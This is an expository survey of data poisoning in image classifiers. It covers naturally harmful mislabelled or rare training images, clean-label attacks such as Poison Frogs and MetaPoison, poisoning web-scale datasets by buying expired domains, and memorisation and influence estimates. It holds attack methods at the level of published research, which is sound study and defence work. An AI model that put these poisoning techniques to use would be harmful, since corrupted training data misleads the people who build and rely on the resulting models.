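# Naturally occurring poisoned examples in image training data and synthetic clean-label poisoning

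## Hard images, natural poisons and manufactured poisons

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Its behaviour comes almost entirely from the labelled images in its training set. Most of these images have little effect individually, but a few each cause the trained model to misclassify another picture that it would otherwise get right. Such images can occur by accident, because large datasets contain many odd, unclear and wrongly labelled photographs, or an attacker can create them. Data poisoning means altering or adding training images so that the trained model errs in a way somebody intended. In a clean-label attack, every altered image still carries the label a human would give it.

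### How one training image moves a decision boundary

A neural network starts training with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. For each training image, it computes a probability for every class, and a loss function turns the probability of the labelled class into a penalty, called the loss. This function is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.1 if the network gives the label a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it gives the label 1%. The gradient lists how steeply the loss changes with each weight. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, takes a small random batch of images, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the batch's loss, and repeats this over many passes through the data.

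The layers of an image classifier before the last one turn pixels into a shorter list of numbers, called the image's features. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines feature space as the output of the second-to-last layer, which is 2,048 numbers per image in one of the networks attacked. The last layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. The decision boundary between two classes is where their sums are equal. This boundary is flat in feature space, so with only two features it would be a straight line.

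For the last layer, the effect of one training step has a simple form. After a step of size $\eta$ on a training image $x$ with label $y$, the score of class $y$ on any other image $t$ rises by

$$\eta\,\bigl(1-p_y(x)\bigr)\,f(x)\cdot f(t)$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability the network currently gives the label, and $f(x)$ and $f(t)$ are the two lists of features (the formula leaves out a constant term). The dot product at the end is large when the same features are strong in both images. So a training image has leverage over a test image when the network fits the training image badly and the two share features.

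For example, suppose there are two classes, dog and fish, and two features. The training set has dogs at (0, 0) and (0, 4) and fish at (4, 0) and (6, 4). Suppose also that training produces the straight line with the widest gap to the nearest point on either side, which here is the vertical line where the first feature equals 2. A fish outside the training set, at (4.5, 4), lies well to the right of this line and is classified as a fish.

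Adding one training image at (4, 4) with the label "dog" forces the line to move, because the old line puts that image among the fish and its loss is high. The widest-gap line becomes $2x_1 - x_2 = 6$, a tilt of about 27 degrees, with the fish where $2x_1 - x_2$ is greater than 6. All five training points are on the correct side. The unseen fish at (4.5, 4) scores 5 and is now classified as a dog. Another unseen fish, at (4, 1), scores 7 and is still classified as a fish, so an ordinary accuracy check could easily miss the change.

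The example holds the features fixed, as in transfer learning, where one trains only the last layer or layers of an existing network. Training from scratch starts every layer from random weights and updates all of them, so the network can also fit an awkward image by changing its features and leaving the boundary roughly where it was.

### Rare, ambiguous, mislabelled or manufactured

The arithmetic is the same whatever kind of image produced the point at (4, 4). It might be a rare but correctly labelled image, such as a photograph of a dog swimming, which looks unlike other dog photographs. It might be an ambiguous picture with both a dog and a fish in it, or a fish that somebody mislabelled "dog". Or it might be a manufactured poison. To make one, an attacker takes a photograph of a dog, called the base image, and adjusts its pixels until its features are close to those of the target image,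 the photograph of a fish that the attacker wants misclassified. Rare, ambiguous and mislabelled images are all hard examples, meaning that models often misclassify them unless they have trained on them.

Hard examples are common. ImageNet is the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled its validation set, the 50,000 images used to measure accuracy, from scratch. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed no object from any class. One image labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another is labelled as a Saharan horned viper but shows a sidewinder. The two snakes look nearly identical to a non-expert, and the annotators confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist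 in Utah.

Such percentages depend heavily on what the annotators count. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) compares earlier audits of the same set. One put label errors at about 20%, and another reported about 15% of images as multilabel and 6% as ambiguous. These figures are also for validation images, which models do not train on. There is less evidence about the training images. In one cross-validation exercise, about 90% of their labels agreed with what models predicted, and a disagreement is not necessarily an error.

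The kinds of hard example are difficult to tell apart because many measures of difficulty give them similar scores. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a network on half of a dataset until it fitted every image, then continued training on the other half alone and recorded when the network began to permanently misclassify each image from the first half. The network forgot mislabelled images quickly and rare ones slowly. The researchers also tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after giving 10% of the images random wrong labels. When they ranked images by how soon the network forgot them, a mislabelled image came above a clean one 94% of the time, compared with 58% to 90% for measures taken during the first round of training.

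Random wrong labels are an easy case, though, since real errors look more like the viper. When the task was telling horses from aeroplanes, horses against the sky were among the first images the network forgot, although their labels were correct. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two images of moles, one correctly labelled but hard and one mislabelled as melanoma, and finds that the network's uncertainty about them follows nearly the same curve throughout training. Persistent disagreement between the network's predictions and the given label is a better clue that the label is wrong.

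### What "naturally occurring poison" means

"Natural poison" is not a settled technical term, and it nearly contradicts the common definitions of poisoning, which don't cover a photograph that harms a model by accident. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines poisoning as the "deliberate injection" of malicious samples. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as an adversarial attack during training (2025).

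Several related terms refer to patterns that change a model's prediction when they appear in a test image, rather than to particular training images whose presence does harm. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) uses "natural backdoor" for such a pattern in a model trained normally on clean data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) uses "natural Trojans" for similar weaknesses, and Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) prefer the term in their title, *Statistical Adversaries*.

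From here on, a naturally occurring poison is an unaltered image, with the label its dataset gave it, whose presence in training makes the model more likely to get some other image wrong, whether or not anyone intended this. "Poison" alone has its usual meaning, a training image that makes the model err in a way someone intended. A hard example is not necessarily a natural poison, since it may not reduce accuracy on any other image, and one photograph can reduce accuracy on some test images while improving it on others. Two measures quantify such effects. The memorisation score is how much more likely a model is to label a training image correctly when that image is in its training set, and influence is the change in accuracy on one image from including another in training.

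### Three senses of "reproduced"

A natural poison that appeared only once might be a fluke, so it matters whether the effect can be reproduced. "Reproduced" can mean three different things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most basic sense is that the effect returns when somebody retrains the same architecture on the same data with new random numbers. This is a harder test than it sounds. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured

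$$\tau(z_j, z) = L(z;\theta_{\setminus j}) - L(z;\theta)$$

which is the loss on test image $z$ when training image $z_j$ is left out, minus the loss when it is included. (For a natural poison this number is negative.) They used 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, covered all 250,000 pairs, repeated the training ten times with and without the image, and tested whether each effect differed from zero. The average p-value was 0.69 when the starting weights varied and 0.49 when only the order of the images did. In other words, the typical effect of one image was lost in the noise. Pairs with a stable effect did exist, but they were rare.

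These datasets were tiny and the network was small, but one image in 500 should, if anything, have more influence than one in 50,000, so the problem seems unlikely to go away at scale. *f-INE* (2025) also finds that influence scores are inconsistent across random seeds. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats the outcome of training as a random variable and compares its whole distribution with and without an image, which also detects images that change only the spread of outcomes. On any of these accounts, one pair of training runs is weak evidence that an image is a natural poison.

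Reproducing an effect can also mean finding it in other architectures, which suggests that its cause lies in the data. Mandal and colleagues report that their statistical signals in ImageNet change predictions in a predictable direction and transfer between architectures. This result is about patterns, so it doesn't show that the harm done by single training images transfers too.

Finally, somebody may be able to produce the effect on purpose. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a picture from another class pushed the model's prediction towards "cat". They argue from cases like this that a planted trigger can't be distinguished from an ordinary feature of the dataset without assumptions about the data or the attack.

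### Kinds of attack

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, sort poisoning attacks by goal, and NIST follows much the same scheme.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Training images only | One chosen test image, or a few |
| Backdoor | Training images, and later the test image, which must contain the trigger | Any image containing the trigger, which goes to a chosen class |
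| Availability | Training images only | Test images in general |

A trigger is a chosen pattern or object, such as a small coloured square or a pair of sunglasses. The fall in accuracy usually reveals an availability attack, but targeted and backdoor attacks barely reduce accuracy on other images.

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker assigns wrong labels, which makes targeted poisoning almost trivial. As Shafahi and colleagues point out, the attacker need only add the target image to the training data under the wrong label and let the network overfit. Something similar may happen by accident. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, ImageNet's makers removed duplicate images only within a class, so copies of one photograph can remain in the dataset under different labels.

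Clean-label attacks suit an attacker who cannot control the labelling, such as one who leaves images on the web for others to collect and annotate. Zhao and colleagues define these attacks slightly differently, by whether the image keeps its original label. The two definitions differ for images whose original label was already wrong, and ImageNet is known to contain some.

The poison budget is the number or share of training images that the attacker may alter or add. Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network and its weights but not the training data. This assumption is reasonable when the victim builds on a public pretrained network,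 but much less so when the victim trains from scratch. An attacker without the victim's model can make poisons on a surrogate model and hope that they also work on the victim's. Cinà and colleagues also specify whether the attacker has the exact test image in advance, which earlier work often left unstated. An attack built around one image should not be expected to work on others, even in the same class.

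### Choosing poisons as a two-level problem

The attacker picks the images, but the victim does the training. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, write the attacker's problem as

$$X_p^* = \arg\min_{X_p}\; L_{\text{adv}}\bigl(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\, \theta^*(X_p)\bigr)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta^*(X_p) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{train}}\bigl(X_c \cup X_p,\, Y;\, \theta\bigr)$$

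In the lower line, the victim trains the model by finding the weights $\theta$ with the smallest loss on the clean images $X_c$ and the poisons $X_p$, all with their correct labels $Y$. In the upper line, the attacker chooses the poisons so that a model with those weights assigns the target image $x_t$ to the wrong class $y_{\text{adv}}$. Each poison must stay close to its base image, here within 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel plus a slight shift of colour. For an availability attack, the attacker instead chooses poisons that maximise the model's loss on a set of clean images.

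To improve a poison, the attacker needs to know how a change in one of its pixels would alter the finished weights. For small models with a single best solution, calculus supplies the answer:

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dX_p} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_{X_p}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Early attacks on support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, worked along these lines. But $H$ has one row and one column per weight. A network with 620,000 weights, which is very small, already gives it some 385 billion entries. A deep network also has no single best set of weights, so $\theta^*$ depends on the starting weights and the order of the batches as well as on the data. Tracing the effect back through every training step would mean about 100,000 steps in the setting of Huang and colleagues.

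They look two steps ahead instead, and average over 24 surrogate models at different stages of training, because poisons made on a single surrogate overfitted to it and failed on newly initialised networks. Even an exact solution for one training run would not be what an attacker needs, since the victim's run will be different. They count an attack as successful only if the victim's model classifies the target as $y_{\text{adv}}$. The attack success rate, which is a contested measure, is the share of attempts that succeed.

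### Getting poisons into a real dataset

All of this assumes that an attacker can get images into someone's training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this is cheap. Many large datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images themselves. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one controls what the next user downloads from it. They estimated that 60 dollars a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned web images. In LAION-400M, that is roughly 40,000 images. On the day COYO-700M was released, 1,000 dollars would already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

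The buyer controls the images but not the captions. Researchers tested whether this was enough to poison a model by replacing 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset) and training a model on the result. The attack changed the classification of the chosen image in 60% of cases, though this percentage is rough because it comes from one trained model and ten classes. The result is also weak evidence about clean-label attacks in the strict sense, because nobody checks these datasets by hand and the poisons need not match their captions or look innocent.

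*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* found no sign that anyone had poisoned a dataset by buying expired domains and replacing their images. In CC3M, an older dataset, only one domain had both a new owner and changed images, and its owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. Anyone who trained on that download got an advertisement paired with the original image's caption, an unintended label error. By August 2022, about 183 million images in LAION-400M differed measurably from the originals, but none of the few thousand domains sampled looked malicious.

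The proposed defence is to publish a cryptographic hash (a fingerprint) of each file so that users can discard any file that has changed. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted it, but several large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, still came without hashes. The check also discards every image that a website has only resized or re-encoded.

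## Which images a network memorises, and which test images they help

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated how much individual training images change a network's accuracy on those same images and on each test image. They used ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images; CIFAR-100, with 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes; and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Networks memorised a large share of ordinary photographs, and some of those photographs were the main reason a network classified a particular test image correctly. Feldman and Zhang looked for training images that help, so their study is only indirect evidence about natural poisons, but their method can also measure harm.

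### Scoring an image by leaving it out

Let $S$ be the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without image $i$, and $h$ a model that the training procedure $A$ produces. The memorisation score of image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ is

$$\operatorname{mem}(i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. The influence of the same image on a test image $x'_j$ with label $y'_j$ has the same form:

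$$\operatorname{infl}(i,j)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]\;-\;\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]$$

Memorisation is therefore an image's influence on itself. A score near 1 means the model gets the image right only if it was trained on that image. Images with such scores are atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. A natural poison has negative influence on some other image.

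Measuring these quantities directly means retraining many times without one image, then doing the same for every other image. An estimate with standard deviation $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs per image, so 50,000 images and $\sigma = 0.1$ would take about five million runs. One CIFAR-100 run took Feldman and Zhang about four hours on one GPU, so five million would have taken more than 2,000 years of GPU time.

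### Random subsets instead of single removals

Feldman and Zhang solved this by leaving out many images at once. They trained each model on a random 70% of the training set, so any given image was present for about 70% of the models and absent for the rest. The memorisation score is the accuracy on that image among models trained with it, minus the accuracy among models trained without it. The two groups also differ in which other images they had, but only at random, so those differences average out. The same collection of models can therefore give estimates for all images and all pairs. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

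For example, suppose there are ten models, and seven of them trained on a particular photograph of a bee.

| Image to classify | Correct, of the 7 models with the bee | Correct, of the 3 models without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bee itself | 6 | 1 | 0.86 − 0.33 = 0.52 |
| Test image A | 5 | 1 | 0.71 − 0.33 = 0.38 |
| Test image B | 3 | 3 | 0.43 − 1.00 = −0.57 |

The bee has a memorisation score of 0.52. Training on it helps models classify test image A and hurts them on test image B, so it looks like a natural poison for B, though ten models are far too few to be sure. If one more of the three models trained without the bee had labelled it correctly, the bee's memorisation score would have been 0.19. With 2,000 models, about 1,400 would be trained with the image and 600 without it, and the standard error of the difference in accuracy between the two groups would be at most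 about 0.024.

The drawback is that the method measures an image's effect within a dataset 30% smaller than the real one. Larger subsets would be closer to the full dataset but would leave fewer models trained without any given image, so 70% is a rough compromise.

### Memorised images and the test images they help

On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. Memorised images therefore contribute somewhat more to accuracy than ordinary ones, probably because most images in a random sample are easy and removing them has little effect. Some memorised images could still be harmful, since this comparison only measures the net effect of the whole group.

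To find individual effects, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image with the same label. The training image had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raise accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs | Different test images in them | Share of the test set | Test images with only one influential training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
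| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |

They then removed the influential training images from CIFAR-100 and trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, 100 times with them and 100 times without. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and the 888 images account for 2.38 of those 2.54 points. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because it comes from new training runs on the full dataset rather than from the subset estimates. Overall accuracy on the other 9,112 test images barely changed, though gains on some could have cancelled losses on others.

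Among these pairs, influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and in those pairs the two images usually look very similar without coming from the same set of photographs.

### Whether the pairs recur

Feldman and Zhang ran the selection twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 new models each time. The two runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each set also appeared in the other.

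Only about one in 5,000 of CIFAR-100's five million same-label pairs of a training image and a test image passed the thresholds. This is consistent with the finding of Nguyen, Seo and Oh that the typical effect of one image disappears in the noise of training, if nearly all pairs have no measurable effect and a few have a stable one. Somebody who trained a handful of models could easily miss even a stable effect, because an influence of 0.15 changes the outcome in only about one training run in seven.

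Three other architectures (ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet) gave similar sets of memorised images and influential pairs, and the differences in these results seemed to follow differences in the architectures' accuracy. The comparison covers only CIFAR-100 and convolutional networks, not vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

### Training only the last layer

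Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that reduced training time by a factor of 720. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features fixed, and trained only a new last layer on each random subset. With this method, 38 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network on each subset.

The last layer had almost nothing left to memorise because the fixed features came from a network that had already trained on every image, including those that a given subset left out. That network had moved each memorised image close to others of its class. The test accuracies are also evidence for this. New last layers trained on 70% of the images reached 75.8%, almost the same as the original network's 75.9%, while full networks trained on 70% of the images reached only 72.3%.

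The shortcut still produced 457 pairs with an influence above 0.15, but the two images in most pairs did not look alike. Last-layer estimates can therefore be badly wrong about a network trained from scratch.

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence for a vision transformer. They gave every ImageNet training image a second, random label and trained a small extra layer to predict it from the network's features, without changing the rest of the network. The extra layer got about 70% of the random labels right from the final features, which is possible only if those features identify individual images. It got almost none right from the features after the first block.

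### Why useful rare images look like mistakes

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a network has to memorise this much to be as accurate as possible on data such as photographs.

In his model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. The mixture is "long-tailed", meaning that a few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare. A training set of $n$ images will contain just one image from some of the rare ones. If such a subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all images, more of its images are likely to appear in testing, and memorising the single example helps to classify them. If it is far rarer, memorising the example is practically useless. But a learner can't tell from one example how common the subpopulation is, so if it avoids memorising useless outliers, it will also miss useful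 rare images.

Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error rate:

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}\;+\;\tau_1\cdot\mathbf{E}[\text{lone training examples the model gets wrong}]$$

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbf{E}\bigl[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\bigr]}{\mathbf{E}\bigl[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\bigr]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation, and $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ is proportional to its chance of appearing exactly once among $n$ images. So $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appeared once, and the model's accuracy falls by $\tau_1$ for each lone example it fails to fit.

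His numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training images, and the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the training images are then lone examples, and each one that the model does not fit raises its error by at least $0.47/n$ on average. A model that memorised none of them would lose about 7 percentage points of accuracy. For comparison, even the best possible model for ten equally common classes has an error of about 15%. If every lone example came from the rarest subpopulation, failing to fit one would raise the error by only $0.09/n$.

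When a mislabelled image has many similar images in the dataset, the model can learn the right label from them, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm. When an image has no similar images, the model does best on average by memorising its label, as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. It will sometimes memorise a mistake as a result.

The high-influence pairs are good evidence for this theory because most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as it predicts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reuses the estimator on a different task, predicting sums of digits, with 100 models that each trained on 80% of the data. Examples with the rare digit 9 had an average score of 2.41 (in units of loss rather than accuracy), but the scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.54.

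A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings extend to more typical data. The claim that nobody can tell useful images from useless ones applies only to a learner that has nothing but the dataset. The annotators who traced the "horned viper" to a biologist in Utah had other information. Filters that discard hard images without such information risk losing useful ones, because a high difficulty score may mark an image that the model needs to memorise (*Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, 2026).

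### How many labels are wrong

The share of memorised images that are mislabelled depends on how common label errors are. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag test images whose labels disagreed with a model's predictions, then showed each flagged image to five crowd workers. They counted a label as an error when fewer than three of the five workers chose it.

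| Test set | Images | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Error rate | Errors where most workers agreed on another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (validation) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 |

The workers saw only flagged images, so these rates leave out every error the algorithm missed. However, only about half of the errors in ImageNet and CIFAR-100 had a clear replacement label. For the rest, the workers could not agree, saw both classes, or saw neither.

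Volkov and colleagues found a figure about twice as high, 12%, for the same ImageNet images. Their counts imply that the 12% includes images with no object from any ImageNet class, while about 8% of images show at least one ImageNet class but not the labelled one.

None of these error rates covers training images, but they allow a rough estimate of how many memorised images are mislabelled. If 5.85% of CIFAR-100's training labels were wrong, the roughly 2,900 mislabelled images could make up at most a sixth of the 18,099 that the network memorised. If 12% of ImageNet's training labels were wrong, mislabelled images could make up at most a little over a third of those scoring at least 0.3. So unless the training labels are much worse than the test labels, most memorised images are correctly labelled but unusual.

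### Harmful pairs that the study did not count

Feldman and Zhang counted only pairs with the same label and positive influence, so their totals of 1,641 pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100 do not measure how common natural poisons are. The same-label rule is reasonable because the long-tail theory only explains help within a subpopulation, and because the rule reduces noise in the estimates. But a fish labelled "dog" would most likely harm predictions on test images of fish, and those pairs are excluded because their labels differ and the influence is negative. The method estimates negative influence as readily as positive, as with test image B above, but Feldman and Zhang do not report how many large negative influences there were. Experiments that remove or relabel a few training images to change one prediction test harm more directly.

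Some of the pairs they counted as helpful may involve harm, because they scored models against the benchmark's own labels. Northcutt and colleagues found that errors in such labels are mostly systematic. Larger networks had learned the dataset's usual mistakes, so on mislabelled test images they matched the wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. If a training photograph and a test photograph both show a sidewinder but are both labelled "horned viper", the training image counts as helping, although it teaches the network an error.

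### Later checks and disputes

Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, checked the subset method against actual removal. For each of 150 random CIFAR-100 images, they trained a network without that image and compared it with a network trained on everything. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the subset estimates. This is decent support for the subset method, given that the direct scores were very noisy because they trained only one network per removal.

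They also found that the scores depend on the dataset and the network as well as the image. With 25,000 training images in each case, the mean score was above 0.4 for 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and below 0.2 for CIFAR-10. Deeper networks gave lower scores, though they also overfitted in this experiment.

Researchers still use the published CIFAR-100 scores as a reference, for example in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026). Others use substitutes that take less compute. One, described in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), is the loss on an image averaged over all passes through the training data. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) showed that an attacker who sees only a model's outputs can manufacture images with high memorisation scores, and that the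 substitutes are vulnerable too.

Becker and colleagues dispute what Feldman and Zhang's score measures. They computed how well a network could predict each CIFAR-100 image's random second label, averaged over 50 training runs, and found almost no correlation with the score (0.08). They argue that the score measures whether the model can work out an image's label from the rest of the dataset, or equivalently how unusual the image is. Two near-identical odd photographs would both get low scores even if the network had memorised both. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) raises the same problem with near-duplicates for language models.

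This objection is right about removing one image at a time, but the subset method reduces the problem. Suppose a network needs to train on at least one of the two photographs to classify either correctly. A model trained without one still has the other 70% of the time, so each photograph scores about 0.3 instead of 0. The objection also matters less for influence, because an image with a near-duplicate in the training set really does have little effect by itself when the network can learn the same thing from the other image.

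Becker and colleagues' other experiments give more direct evidence on whether memorisation helps. They penalised the network whenever the extra layer could predict the random labels, which discourages features specific to one image. On ImageNet, this raised a vision transformer's test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered test accuracy, partly because some test images are near-duplicates of training images, so memorising the training images helps.

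The ImageNet gain is fairly weak evidence against the long-tail theory. The penalty applied only to the last block, and memorisation increased in some of the earlier ones. When the penalty covered all twelve blocks, test accuracy did not improve. The gain also appeared only when the network trained on a large fraction of ImageNet. In a version of the dataset with some deliberately small classes, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. This fits with theoretical work summarised in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026), in which the need to memorise gradually falls with more data and also depends on how one defines memorisation.

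In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 small networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they disagreed more as they became more confident, and the class they chose depended on their starting weights. This suggests that a memorised wrong label may affect different test images in each training run, which would make natural poisons harder to reproduce than helpful images. But every label in this experiment was random, and a few wrong labels among thousands of correct ones may well have different effects.

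## Outlier images that pull training in opposite directions

In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) followed individual images through training, whereas Feldman and Zhang compared finished models. They found pairs of small groups of images that share a strong visual feature but carry different labels, so a step that lowers the loss on one group raises it on the other. They call these opposing signals. Their experiments are good evidence that a small number of unaltered photographs can disturb training, but not evidence of natural poisoning, because Rosenfeld and Risteski did not test whether removing the photographs changed the finished model's predictions.

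### Finding the groups

In their main experiment, Rosenfeld and Risteski train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from all the training images and so avoids the randomness of small batches. After a step, they compute how much the loss changed on each training image, select the images with the largest increases and decreases, and group them by eye.

One pair of groups has bright blue sky in the background. Most such images in CIFAR-10 show planes, but some show birds or other things. After one training step, the network gives "plane" a higher probability for every image with sky, which lowers the loss on the planes and raises it on the rest. The next step reverses this. Another pair consists of cars and trucks with visible wheels and headlights, which are relevant to the label but don't distinguish cars from trucks.

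The images were selected for large changes in loss, so their instability alone proves little. The more informative finding is that they fall into pairs of groups that share a feature but have losses that move in opposite directions. The evidence for this is visual. Rosenfeld and Risteski give no exact definition of a feature or an outlier, and they did not measure whether other people would sort the images the same way. They print the unsorted images for ResNet-18, VGG-11 (an older convolutional network) and a small vision transformer, at four points in training and from several random starts. The same kind of pattern appears each time, although the groups and their order vary. Plain colours dominate early in training and textures later.

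It is also unclear how few images are responsible. The plots show twenty images per group, or 0.04% of the training set, but that cutoff is arbitrary. In the version published in 2024, Rosenfeld and Risteski report that the loss rises on about half of all training images at any given step, so the outliers are the extreme end of an effect that occurs across the whole dataset.

### From balance to a loss spike

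Rosenfeld and Risteski explain the spikes with a toy example in which one direction in weight space controls how far the network takes sky to mean "plane". A version with numbers makes the steps easier to follow. Let $a$ be the strength of the network's response to sky, and $w$ the weight that turns this response into evidence for "plane". Suppose that half of the sky images are planes and that the network has no other way to tell them from the rest. The losses on the two groups are

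$$L_{\text{plane}}=\ln(1+e^{-aw}),\qquad L_{\text{other}}=\ln(1+e^{aw})$$

Early in training, the network can't yet distinguish a bird from a plane, but it responds to sky. The quickest way to reduce the loss is to predict each class with a probability equal to its frequency among sky images. Here that means $w=0$, the floor of a valley in the loss, where both groups have a loss of 0.69 and their gradients are equal and opposite.

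The valley then becomes narrower. Training amplifies features that help to predict labels and suppresses random noise. Sky isn't noise, since it carries real information about the label, so the network keeps it and $a$ grows. This makes the same small change in $w$ much more costly:

| Response to sky | Loss on planes at $w=0.2$ | Loss on other sky images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=10$ | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.13 |
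| $a=20$ | 0.02 | 4.02 | 2.02 |

The curvature at the valley floor is $a^2/4$, so doubling the response quadruples it. The largest curvature of the full training loss in any direction is called its sharpness, $\lambda$. Near the floor, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the floor by $1-\eta\lambda$, so oscillations die out if $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$ and grow if it is above. With $\eta=0.1$ the threshold is 20, and at a sharpness of 21 each step carries the network to the other side of the valley and 10% further out. After 24 steps, it is about ten times as far from the floor. Sky images contribute to the full loss only in proportion to their number, so a rare feature has to be very strong to push the sharpness over the threshold.

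For a while, this barely affects the overall loss. If sky images are 1% of the data, even the losses in the bottom row of the table add only about 0.013 to it. But the oscillation keeps growing until the overall loss spikes.

The spike can also end the instability. At the valley floor, the average loss on sky images doesn't depend on $a$, so these images don't stop the response from growing. Away from the floor, a stronger response means a higher average loss, as the table shows, so gradient descent weakens the response. This widens the valley, and the cycle can begin again. Alternatively, the weights may jump far enough to land in a different valley.

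Researchers already knew that sharpness often rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays near it while the loss continues to fall unevenly, a pattern called the edge of stability. Rosenfeld and Risteski conjecture that opposing signals are a direct cause. The main evidence is that the groups' oscillations grow just before the overall loss spikes, but a common cause could produce both. The question is still open. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes several competing accounts and notes that influential earlier work assumed, without specifying a mechanism, that sharpness rises.

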